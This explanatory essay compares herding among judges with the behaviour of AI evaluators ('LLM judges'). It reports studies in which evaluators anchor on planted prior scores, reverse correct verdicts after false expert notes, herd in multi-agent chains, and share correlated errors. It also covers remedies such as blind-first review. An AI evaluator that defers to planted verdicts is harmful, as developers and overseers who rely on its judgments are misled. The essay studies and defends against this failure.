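Appeals courts generally decide questions of law without deferring to the trial judge, but they read the trial judge's ruling, so it may still anchor them. By Posner and Vermeule's reasoning, giving the ruling no weight wastes evidence, but the waste can be small. If three appeals judges and the trial judge are each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of the three appeals judges is right 78.4 per cent of the time. Counting the trial judge as a fourth vote, and tossing a coin to break ties, leaves that figure unchanged. The trial judge's view would be worth more if the trial judge were more accurate, or if the appeals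 judges had all made the same mistake.

Separate opinions and dissents protect later judges more than the judges deciding the current case. A judge who publishes a dissent has already heard the colleagues' views and could have given in to them. But later courts can see from the dissent that at least one judge read the case differently. A disadvantage of the two-step vote is that later courts would lose this information, because judges who update as Posner and Vermeule recommend would often have no reason left to dissent.

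Courts can see each other's decisions. Moukawsher complains that when businesses claimed on their insurance for closures during the Covid-19 pandemic, some courts cited the number of earlier decisions for the insurers instead of the reasoning in them. When one court disagreed, others dismissed it as an outlier without explaining why it was wrong. Moukawsher proposes that judges give reasons whenever they follow or reject a ruling that doesn't bind them. That would expose some copying, but a judge could still decide to go along with the majority and write the reasons afterward.

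There is little direct evidence that any of these procedures makes courts more accurate. Judges do seem to influence each other. On US appeals panels, a judge's votes correlate with the political affiliation of the other two judges as well as the judge's own, but this doesn't show whether the influence improves decisions. Research outside courts gives mixed results. Alpern and Chen cite a laboratory study by Frey and van de Rijt, *Social influence undermines the wisdom of the crowd in sequential decision making*, and work by Celis, Krafft and Kobe, which found that voting in sequence can identify better online content than voting independently does.

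### The price of independence

Independent judgment takes more work because several judges must study a question that one of them could have answered for all. Shi notes that the International Court of Justice can skip Notes in incidental proceedings, such as preliminary disputes, to save time.

Independent decision-making also produces inconsistent rulings. Two courts that decide independently, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, will disagree 42 per cent of the time, so people with identical cases will often get different results.

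A legal system can limit this by letting judges decide independently at first and making the answer binding later. Vermeule recommends something similar in *True and False Humility* (Ius & Iustitium, 2020), an essay on *June Medical Services v. Russo*. Chief Justice Roberts dissented in 2016 when the Supreme Court struck down Texas abortion regulations by 5 to 3. Four years later, he cast the deciding vote to strike down similar regulations in Louisiana, reasoning that the first decision was now precedent and quoting Burke in support. Vermeule objects that if the first decision binds everyone, the accumulated wisdom Burke valued comes only from the judges in the first majority. Later judges would contribute more information by treating the second case as new.

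Vermeule points to legal systems in which a single decision isn't enough to make a precedent, and mentions an unverified account that Mexico's Supreme Court had to decide a point the same way five times without contradiction. Suppose a rule becomes binding only after five consecutive rulings agree. If each ruling rests on an independent reading that is right 70 per cent of the time, the binding rule is right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent if the first ruling binds. But if judges follow earlier rulings whenever these outweigh their own reading, the five rulings usually rest on the first two that agreed, and the rule is right only 84.5 per cent of the time. Requiring several decisions therefore helps much less if judges defer to the early ones.

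When judges rule independently, it takes about 16 cases on average to get five consecutive rulings that agree, and about five of those cases go to the wrong party. If a thousand disputes will eventually depend on the rule, the wait is worthwhile, because the courts would decide only about 30 of them wrongly on average, compared with 300 if the first ruling were binding. If only a dozen disputes will ever arise, the wait is harder to justify. The courts would have only about an even chance of settling the rule at all, and they would decide about 3 of the 12 cases wrongly on average, compared with 3.6 if the first ruling were binding.

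## AI evaluators that are shown earlier verdicts

The International Court of Justice doesn't circulate its judges' Notes, which contain their first views of a case, until all of them are ready. But software that uses language models as judges often passes one model's verdict on to the next, sometimes only because the developers didn't think to remove it.

An AI evaluator, which developers often call an "LLM judge", is a language model that scores, compares or approves work. It usually receives a task, an answer and a list of criteria, and returns a score or a decision to accept or reject. The answer might be a summary, a piece of code or the full record of another AI system's attempt at a long job. AI systems now produce far more of this work than people could grade by hand.

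### How earlier verdicts reach an evaluator

An AI evaluator may see an earlier verdict in a revision loop, where a model writes a draft, the evaluator scores it, and the model tries again if the draft falls short. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that the old score may still be in the prompt, the text the evaluator reads before it answers, when the new draft arrives. In a system with several stages, a cheap classifier may label each item before a more capable evaluator sees it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, identify notes from human reviewers as another source of earlier verdicts.

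Developers sometimes supply earlier scores on purpose. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes prompts that include a similar example with its score, to give the evaluator a fixed point of comparison and make its scores vary less.

Evaluators that judge many items in one session also see their own earlier verdicts, but these can make them less likely to repeat the previous verdict. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), three evaluators accepted or rejected the same 30 research proposals in 200 different orders. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepted 73.0 per cent of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6 per cent of those right after an acceptance. The other two behaved similarly. So an earlier verdict does not always produce herding, and the closest parallel to precedent is a verdict on the same item or an earlier version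 of it.

### Random scores presented as real ones

Kapetanovic and colleagues gave eight evaluators 20 fixed texts, five each from summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Another model had written the texts to be competent but not exceptional. The evaluators scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

Each evaluator saw every text with three prompts. One contained only the task, the answer and the criteria. Another added that the answer was a revision. The third also gave the attempt number and a prior score, which was presented as genuine but which the researchers had drawn at random from between 0 and 3.99. With 100 repetitions at each of four settings for the randomness of the model's output, the researchers attempted 192,000 evaluations and got 185,271 usable scores.

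The table compares the prompt that included a prior score with the plain one.

| Evaluator | Change in average score | Change in share of texts that passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
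| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

For every evaluator except Llama 3.1 8B, the fall was larger than the choice of texts could easily explain, although for two of the seven it was tiny. Claude's fall varied a lot between texts, and the data are compatible with a true average fall of anywhere from 0.25 to 1.14 points. The average fall was 0.05 points for code review and about 0.3 for each of the other three categories.

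Scores for good texts have more room to fall than to rise, which might have exaggerated the effect. But scores also fell in 50 of the 60 combinations of evaluator and text where the evaluator's initial average was between 3 and 4.5, and the average fall was 0.23. Every prior score was below the pass mark, so the experiment can't show whether a high one would have raised scores.

### Wrong labels on real messages

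Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns against rules. People had classified each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. A small language model had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly.

GPT-4.1 then judged the 222 messages that the small model had labelled incorrectly. It was right on 21.6 per cent of them when it did not see the earlier label, and on 11.3 per cent when the prompt included that label. Telling GPT-4.1 only that it was looking at a revision made almost no difference.

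For the other 219 messages, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 per cent. Of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without a label, it switched to the assigned wrong label on 17, or 10.2 per cent.

The published percentages suggest that GPT-4.1 should not simply have ignored the small model. When GPT-4.1 worked without a label, it disagreed with the small model on 128 messages. The small model was right on 52 of these, GPT-4.1 on 48, and neither on 28. An evaluator that knew this would have had no good reason to prefer its own reading to the small model's. The experiment showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels, so it measured the harm from deferring but not the benefit of seeing the small model's correct answers.

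### Whether the size of the score matters

A judge who treats an earlier verdict as evidence should respond differently to a score of 1.0, which suggests a bad text, than to a score of 3.9, which suggests one that nearly passed.

On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with the plain prompt, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned a revision, and 4.36 when it included a prior score. The probability that its score began with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7 per cent to almost 100 per cent, and was nearly the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this a threshold-like response. They found a weaker version of it in Llama 3.2 3B, and little or no response in two larger Llama models.

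An evaluator that treats every score below 4 simply as a failure would ignore how badly the earlier draft failed, which is most of the information in the score. It might still reasonably infer that the draft had failed, and the next draft may well have some of the same faults.

GPT-4.1 responded differently to a summary. There, each extra point on the prior score raised its own score by 0.27 points. If the evaluator's own reading and the prior score are both noisy measurements of the same quality, with errors that follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule combines them as a weighted average:

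**new score = *w* × prior score + (1 − *w*) × own reading**

GPT-4.1 scored the summary 4.25 when shown no prior score. With *w* at 0.27, the formula predicts an average of 3.77 across the prior scores in the test, and the actual average was 3.82. On this text, GPT-4.1 therefore behaved much like a Bayesian that gave the prior score a little over a third as much weight as its own reading.

That still doesn't show that GPT-4.1 was learning from the score, because people respond the same way to numbers they know are meaningless. Kapetanovic and colleagues recount Tversky and Kahneman's experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The average answer was 25 per cent after a 10 and 45 per cent after a 65. It rose by 0.36 for each point on the wheel, compared with 0.27 for GPT-4.1.

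Telling an evaluator to ignore the prior score is a better test, since a Bayesian evaluator that accepted the instruction would rely only on its own reading. The researchers tested this instruction on the same summary, and separately told GPT-4.1 to reason through each criterion before scoring.

| Extra instruction | Score without a prior score | Score with one | Change | Rise for each extra point of prior score |
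|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Reason step by step | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Disregard earlier scores | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

After the warning to disregard the prior score, the size of that score no longer mattered, but its presence still lowered the new score by about as much as before. The warning raised scores even when the prompt contained no prior score, so the rise in the average from 3.82 to 4.04 on prompts with one does not show that the warning helped. Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4.1 follow the prior score more closely.

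The warning worked better on the messages. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 74.4 per cent with or without a wrong label, and it changed only 4.3 per cent of its correct judgments to match that label. With step-by-step reasoning, it changed 13.4 per cent, though it is unclear from the data whether reasoning increased or reduced the overall loss of accuracy.

When scores fall even though the evaluator was told to ignore the earlier score, the effect looks more like anchoring than learning. It is an unusual kind of anchoring, though, because the effect Tversky and Kahneman found depended on the number. The prompt with a prior score also included an attempt number and a different layout, and the researchers did not test an irrelevant number in the same place, so they can't tell which part of the added text lowered the scores. The detailed tests of the response and of the instructions also used only one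 or two texts each.

### Evaluators that can check for themselves

An evaluator with tools can run the code, query the database and open the files, so it should have less need of other people's verdicts. Brown and colleagues tested four such evaluators on five collections of tasks where an automatic check had established whether an AI system had succeeded. Each evaluator first judged the work on its own, then judged it again with a note, supposedly from an expert, that confidently stated the opposite of its first verdict.

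| Evaluator | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts that a false note reversed | Wrong verdicts that a true note corrected | Accuracy with a note against every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 76% | 38% | 65% | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 24% | 46% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 28% | 42% | 63% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 11% | 33% | 75% |

All four evaluators changed their verdicts more readily when the note was right. This probably reflects some weighing of evidence, since an evaluator should be easier to persuade when its own case is weak. It also isn't foolish for an evaluator that is wrong a quarter of the time to defer to an expert, and nothing in the prompt suggested that the note might be false.

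In some cases, though, the evaluator's own evidence was overwhelming. One task was to move 200 customer records into a database. Without a note, the evaluator confirmed that all 200 had arrived and was 99 per cent confident of success. With the note, it ran much the same checks and described the evidence of success as strong, but then wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence," and judged the work a failure with 70 per cent confidence. A Bayesian would have to believe that such an expert is wrong only about once in 230 cases to move from odds of 99 to 1 for success to odds of 7 to 3 against it.

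Brown and colleagues used a panel of three models, including Opus itself, to classify the harmful reversals. In 75 per cent of Opus's reversals and 67 per cent of Sonnet's, the evaluator had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before overriding it. The other two evaluators more often stopped looking too soon or invented a reason to agree with the note. The Claude models also reversed themselves more often when they had investigated for longer. Longer investigation may not have made them more suggestible, since hard cases take longer and leave more room for doubt.

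The source and wording of the note both mattered. In another test, Sonnet went through a list of possible errors in failed work after a note had said that the work contained them. Of the errors it had not already found, Sonnet reported 80 per cent when the note came from a domain expert, 54 per cent when it came from an automated checker, and 38 per cent when it came from an earlier AI evaluator, though this last note was also worded slightly differently. When the checker's note said the errors were "definitely" there, Sonnet reported 62 per cent of them, compared with 22 per cent when the note said they were only possible.

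Unlike GPT-4.1, whose response to prior scores was flat, Sonnet gave more weight to sources that ought to be more reliable and to more confident claims, as a Bayesian would. The researchers chose the notes without regard to the facts, so Sonnet seems to have given all of them too much weight.

In a separate test with Sonnet, a one-line instruction to distrust earlier verdicts prevented some errors but also some corrections. False notes reversed 18 per cent of correct verdicts without the instruction and 5 per cent with it. True notes corrected 30 per cent of wrong verdicts without it and 12 per cent with it. Posner and Vermeule argue that judges who ignore their colleagues also lose useful information.

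### Models that see what other models chose

The experiments so far involve one earlier verdict. Evaluators that work in groups may see several, and then a herd can form.

Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, asked models multiple-choice questions and then showed them another agent's supposed answer. Models switched 48 per cent of the time when that answer was their own second choice, and 29 per cent of the time when it was the one they had ranked least likely. They also switched more often when their initial confidence was low, as a Bayesian reasoner would.

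Other results fit the rule less well. When there were several peers, models switched more if the prompt listed those who disagreed first, although the order contained no information. If the prompt gave only the number of peers on each side, the models mostly went with the larger group. If it listed the peers one by one, three supporters were usually enough to keep a model from switching, even when more peers disagreed. Models switched most when the prompt included the peers' reasons, mainly on factual questions. This counts against Talley's hope that written opinions prevent herding, because bad reasons can also persuade.

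In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted the Music Lab experiment, in which people chose among unfamiliar songs and could sometimes see how often others had downloaded each one. Each AI agent picked four of 48 song titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. The researchers tested 13 models, each in 17 separate "worlds" with hundreds of agents. Agents could see earlier agents' recommendations in all but one of these worlds.

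When agents could see the counts, the same songs did well in one world and badly in another. The first 30 agents' choices predicted later recommendations better than the songs' appeal to agents who had chosen independently did. This held for 12 of the 13 models when the titles were in random order, and for all 13 when the most popular titles came first.

In the human experiment, popularity moved closer to the songs' independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 worlds. The AI agents showed no consistent correction of this kind. The comparison is rough, because people listened to music while the agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four songs. An agent could also recommend only songs it had chosen to read, so popular songs got more readers as well as more approval. Since there is no correct song and the agents had no private evidence of known strength, the AI experiment shows herding but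 can't identify an informational cascade.

Researchers disagree about whether more capable models herd less. Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models herded less, as did models built to reason before answering. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*. They passed invented credit applications along chains of four agents, each with a different role, such as risk manager or consumer advocate. Agents in chains of small models agreed about 90 per cent of the time and corrected about 20 per cent of errors, while those in chains of large models agreed more than 99.9 per cent of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1 per cent.

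Changing only the order of the agents changed how many applications the chain approved, with the fewest approvals when the risk manager went first, so the agents were influencing each other. High agreement alone would be weak evidence of this, since better models may reach the same verdict independently.

The two results may be compatible. Bajaj and colleagues' large models were older and did not reason before answering, and their agents saw one another's arguments, whereas the song agents saw only counts. A more capable model may be better both at resisting a count and at writing arguments that persuade the next model. Brown and colleagues' findings don't favour either result, because their most accurate evaluator, Opus, was also the one that most often reversed its verdict after seeing false notes.

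### Experiments with private evidence

As with judges, researchers can identify a cascade only if they know what each model would have done alone. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2024) proves that language-model agents that update by Bayes' rule will form a cascade in finite time. The proof does not show whether real models update this way.

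The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from finance. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated an experiment on financial professionals, using four language models in their place. Participants traded an asset in turn, and each had a private signal about its value and could see the earlier trades. Cascades made up 0 to 9 per cent of the models' decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, and about 20 per cent of the professionals'. When the models disregarded their signals, they tended to trade against the crowd.

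Hansen and Lee conclude that the models relied too much on their own information. When the prompt explained how to maximize profit, the models entered cascades when doing so was profitable, but they remained reluctant to follow the crowd. A market is also a poor model of evaluators who judge in sequence, because each purchase raises the price and makes it more expensive to follow earlier buyers. No rising price discourages an evaluator from agreeing with an earlier verdict.

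Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, tested a situation closer to the judge's. Nine models each received a private clue and the verdicts of one to three equally reliable advisers, then gave a verdict and a confidence level. The prompt stated how accurate the clue and the advisers were. In the legal version, the model predicted acquittal or conviction.

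The researchers used the models' stated confidence to estimate how much weight the models gave each source, where 1 is the Bayesian weight. In the legal task, the weight was 0.81 for the private clue and about 1.55 for an adviser's verdict. The table converts the weights for all three tasks into the accuracy that the models in effect attributed to each source.

| Task | Stated accuracy of the clue and of each adviser | Private clue treated as | Adviser treated as | Followed own clue when the evidence was tied |
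|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 54% | 58% | 40% |
| Medical | 67% | 60% | 61% | 54% |
| Investment | 70% | 67% | 65% | 61% |

The models adjusted too little for the advisers' accuracy, giving too much weight to weak advisers and too little to good ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that high uncertainty makes models conform as people do under social pressure. A simpler explanation is that the models treated every adviser as moderately reliable, whatever accuracy the prompt stated. Each level of accuracy also came with a different story, so something in the legal wording may have produced the difference. The models gave human and AI advisers the same weight.

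The figures in the last column affect how often a cascade would be wrong. Suppose that models whose clues were 70 per cent accurate judged in turn, followed their own clue in 61 per cent of ties, and joined any two verdicts that agreed. They would settle on the wrong answer 23 per cent of the time, compared with 15.5 per cent if they always followed their own clue in a tie. With the legal task's figures, they would be wrong 44 per cent of the time, which is almost no improvement on the 45 per cent for a single model using only its own clue.

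That calculation goes beyond the experiment, in which the advisers' verdicts were invented and independent. The experiment did not test whether the models would discount an adviser who had copied another. A real chain can also fail earlier, if the first models don't act on their private information. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports this problem in a simulation of a queueing experiment, where some models with private information did not use it sensibly, so the models behind them could learn little from their choices.

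### What a chain of evaluators would do

The difference between learning from earlier scores and merely anchoring on them matters more when many evaluators work in turn. Suppose several evaluators score the same summary, each sees only the score just before its own, and each would give 4.25 without seeing another score. The first mistakenly gives 1.0.

Bayesian evaluators that knew how the chain worked would give more weight to the previous score as the chain grew, because that score would combine more readings. The tenth evaluator would give its own reading a weight of one-tenth. Evaluators with a fixed pull would always give the previous score a weight of 0.27, as GPT-4.1 did on the summary. Evaluators with a flat response would give a score of 3.82, GPT-4.1's average on that text, after any score below the pass mark.

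| Evaluators | Second score | Third | Fourth | Tenth | Independent readings that a late score is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2.63 | 3.17 | 3.44 | 3.93 | All of them |
| Fixed pull | 3.37 | 4.01 | 4.19 | 4.25 | 1.7 |
| Flat response | 3.82 | 3.82 | 3.82 | 3.82 | 1, with a constant error |

The Bayesian chain gives weight to every earlier score, so it recovers from the mistake much more slowly than the chain with a fixed pull, and the text doesn't reach the pass mark until the thirteenth evaluator. Over many texts, the Bayesian chain would still be the most accurate, because mistakes in both directions would average out. With a fixed pull, the mistake stops affecting later scores almost at once, but good evidence loses its influence just as quickly, so a long chain is little more accurate than a short one.

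With a flat response, the size of the first mistake has no effect, but a text that deserves to pass keeps failing because it failed once. In a revision loop, it would stop failing only if random variation pushed one score above 4. Adding evaluators or averaging their scores would not help, since all the scores would be too low by the same amount.

These figures assume that the evaluators' own errors are unrelated. Real evaluators often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine evaluators that never saw each other's verdicts were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A Bayesian that knew this would give an earlier AI verdict less weight.

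None of the three chains in the table is a cascade, because each score still depends partly on the evaluator's own reading. If Bayesian evaluators passed along only "accept" or "reject", they would behave like the judges in the simple model, and a wrong verdict could become permanent.

Anchored evaluators could produce the same run of matching verdicts if the anchoring were strong enough. That would be a herd rather than a cascade, since Bikhchandani and colleagues define a cascade as a situation in which ignoring one's own information is the best choice. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not find anchoring that strong. Among the messages that the small model had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1 still gave the right answer 68 per cent of the time after seeing a wrong label, so a single wrong label would usually not have started a run of errors.

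## Keeping AI evaluators' judgments independent

Hiding earlier verdicts stops AI evaluators from copying or anchoring on them, but it doesn't make the evaluators independent. Models trained on much the same data, or on each other's output, can make the same mistakes without seeing each other's verdicts, like courts that receive the same misleading brief.

Copies of one model are the extreme case. Two copies given the same summary and instructions differ only through randomness in text generation, so their private readings are almost the same. Little evidence is therefore lost if the second copy follows the first instead of judging alone.

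### What a panel is worth

Error correlation, written ρ, is 0 if two evaluators' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are always wrong on the same cases. Suppose a panel has *n* evaluators with the same error rate, and every pair has the same ρ. The share of the panel that is wrong varies from case to case, with a variance of *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] ÷ *n*, where *v* is the variance for a single evaluator. For *m* independent evaluators, the variance would be *v* ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judgments that the panel is worth:

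**effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]**

Nine evaluators with a ρ of 0.5 are equivalent to 9 ÷ 5, or 1.8, independent evaluators. The effective number stays below 1 ÷ ρ, which is 2 here, however many evaluators join the panel.

| Error correlation (ρ) | 3 evaluators | 9 evaluators | 32 evaluators | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 32 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
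| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

The effective number measures how far errors average out, but not how often a majority is right, which depends on how the errors cluster. Suppose each case has its own chance of a correct verdict, and these chances follow a beta distribution, a standard model for proportions. If the average chance is 70 per cent and ρ is 0.5, a majority of nine is right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for nine independent evaluators. If all nine agree, the odds that they are right are 5.6 to 1, instead of about 2,000 to 1. These odds are close to the 5.4 to 1 in the simple cascade model, although these nine never saw one another's verdicts.

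### Juries that fall short

Real panels look much like this example. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine evaluators from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their average error correlation was 0.39. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. A majority of independent evaluators with the same error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1 per cent of the time.

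An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings. But even on the questions where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent judgments. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the lost accuracy, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

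Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, audited juries made by asking one model the same question several times. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons between two answers, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models. At these values, five votes from a Qwen3 model are worth barely more than one independent vote, and five from a MiniMax model are worth about 1.3.

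Predictions that assumed independent errors typically missed the juries' actual accuracy by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on a second set of comparisons. When Yang and colleagues used the beta model described above, which allows for correlated errors, the typical miss fell to less than one point. Juries that mixed model families were also less accurate than predicted under independence.

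In one example, the smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3 per cent of the comparisons alone, and a jury of five copies was right on 48.2 per cent. Five independent evaluators of the same quality would have been right on only about 43 per cent when voting together, worse than one alone, because each is wrong more often than right. High error correlation limits the harm from a vote among poor evaluators as well as the benefit from a vote among good ones.

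### Measuring shared mistakes

Agreement is a poor measure of error correlation, because accurate evaluators often agree. Suppose two evaluators each accept 90 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of incorrect ones, half of the answers are correct, and the evaluators' mistakes are unrelated. Their verdicts still have a correlation of 0.64. Using that figure in the formula would count nine such evaluators as 1.5 independent judgments instead of nine. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) avoids this mistake by calculating the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers.

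Difficult cases also make errors coincide. If two evaluators are each wrong on 5 per cent of easy cases and 45 per cent of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common, the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.21 even if their mistakes are otherwise unrelated. Correlated errors make a panel less useful whatever the cause, but a correlation like this doesn't show that the evaluators share a flaw from training.

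To look for such flaws, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, ask whether two models fail together more often than difficulty explains. They measure a question's difficulty by the share of other models that get it wrong. From this they estimate each model's chance of failing, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and then average over all questions:

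**share of other models that are right × (1 if both fail, otherwise 0, minus *p*₁ × *p*₂)**

The first factor gives more weight to easy questions. Two unrelated models that each have a 5 per cent chance of failing an easy question would both fail it only once in 400 times, so a joint failure is strong evidence of a shared blind spot.

A second measure tests whether models that fail the same question also choose the same wrong answer. Suppose that 60 per cent of the other models that fail a question choose one wrong option, 30 per cent a second and 10 per cent a third. Two unrelated models that both fail would choose the same option 46 per cent of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). Only matches above that rate count as evidence of dependence. By the same reasoning, the Illinois courts' shared misreading is better evidence of copying than a shared correct answer would be.

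Kuai and colleagues tested 18 models from six families and found dependence within and between families, including among recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three of the models also acted as evaluators. An evaluator's approval of a model's answers tended to be less reliable when the two shared more mistakes, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. This suggests that evaluators miss the mistakes they would make themselves. However, approval also becomes less reliable when a model gives more wrong answers, so the correlation could partly reflect the models' error rates.

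The method can also miss the most widespread mistakes. If nearly all models fail a question because of the same flaw in their training, their shared failure looks like the result of a hard question.

Adjusting for dependence between the evaluators barely improved their combined verdicts. On held-out questions, a majority vote of the three evaluators was right 84.7 per cent of the time. Giving more weight to the more accurate evaluators raised this to 88.1 per cent, and adjusting for dependence as well raised it to 88.2 per cent.

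### Deleting earlier scores

The easiest way to prevent anchoring is to leave earlier scores out of the prompt, since an evaluator cannot anchor on a score it is not shown. Warnings and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably remove the effect of a visible score.

Developers should probably also delete the attempt number and any mention of a revision, in case these affect the verdict. They can keep all of this in a log that the evaluator doesn't see.

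An evaluator that can't see earlier verdicts can't learn from the correct ones. Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research in which human raters with noisy scores became better calibrated after seeing earlier scores. Deleting earlier verdicts also doesn't change the training that copies of one model share, so the copies will go on making the same mistakes.

### Judging blind first

An evaluator can instead reach its own verdict before anyone compares it with the earlier one, as judges do in a two-step vote. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this design in a system that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. A detection model gives each transaction a risk score, an AI investigator gathers evidence, and an AI evaluator then decides whether to flag the transaction. A separate rule flags any transaction linked to a wallet with a very high risk score.

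When the evaluator, Llama 3.1 8B, could see the score, it followed it. On 24 real transactions, it always flagged the transaction when the researchers set the score to 0.9 and never when they set it to 0.1, although the evidence was identical. The researchers had instructed it to match its verdict to the risk level, and the transaction data were anonymous and hard to interpret, so it was partly following instructions. But it also followed the wrong score in 96 per cent of calls on invented cases whose written facts clearly supported the opposite verdict.

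In the blind-first version, the evaluator saw no scores. The system sent a case to human reviewers if the evaluator and the wallet rule disagreed, or if the cited regulations did not support a flag. The table shows how often cases reached human reviewers in repeated runs with 80 legitimate transactions and 8 illicit ones.

| Evaluator | Design | Legitimate transactions sent to people | Illicit transactions sent to people |
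|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Score visible | 50% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Blind first | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Score visible | 57% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Blind first | 73% | 100% |

Llama flagged every transaction when the score was hidden, so its blind verdicts contained no information. Qwen did better, but eight illicit transactions are too few to show that it could tell them from legitimate ones. The blind test still showed that Llama had been copying the score and had no useful judgment of its own.

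The evaluator was not completely blind either, because the investigator had seen the scores while gathering evidence, and this affected how many wallets it looked up and whether it ran out of steps. A statistical model could use these traces alone to tell a high-scoring legitimate transaction from a low-scoring one 80 per cent of the time. To keep an evaluator blind, developers therefore also have to hide earlier verdicts from whatever gathers its evidence.

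Blind-first review takes human time, but a low rate of disagreement may reflect shared errors. Suppose an evaluator and an earlier verdict are each right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 18 per cent of cases and are both wrong on 1 per cent. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, they disagree on only 9 per cent, which halves the reviewers' work, but they are both wrong on 5.5 per cent, so reviewers miss more than five times as many mistakes.

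### Mixing model families

Developers often hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes, but how much this helps seems to depend on the task. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI evaluators to check product data for online shops, reports an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. By the formula, any number of evaluators would be worth at most 1.9 independent judgments if they came from one family, and at most 2.9 if they came from different families.

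*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found a much smaller difference, with correlations of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. The three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel from the equivalent of 2.2 independent judgments to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions.

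Adding many more models doesn't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 judgments when each answer counted as right or wrong. Choosing the panel more carefully helped a little. They started with the five or seven most accurate models and swapped in weaker models for at most two that duplicated the others. The panel's diversity, by their measure, rose by 25 to 56 per cent, and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

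Choosing such a panel requires cases with known answers, and developers would have to choose again as models change. People may add more diversity than another model would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that ten human answers are worth 4 to 5.8 independent ones. That comparison favours people because it treats the majority human answer as correct and assumes that no group of annotators shares a bias.

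### Reviewing settled verdicts at random

If people review only the cases on which evaluators disagree, they miss any mistake that all the evaluators share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, about one in ten of the panel's errors was on a question that all nine models answered the same way. A fresh, blind review of randomly chosen verdicts could find such errors. It would also avoid a weakness of the US courts, where the Supreme Court rarely examines questions on which lower courts agree.

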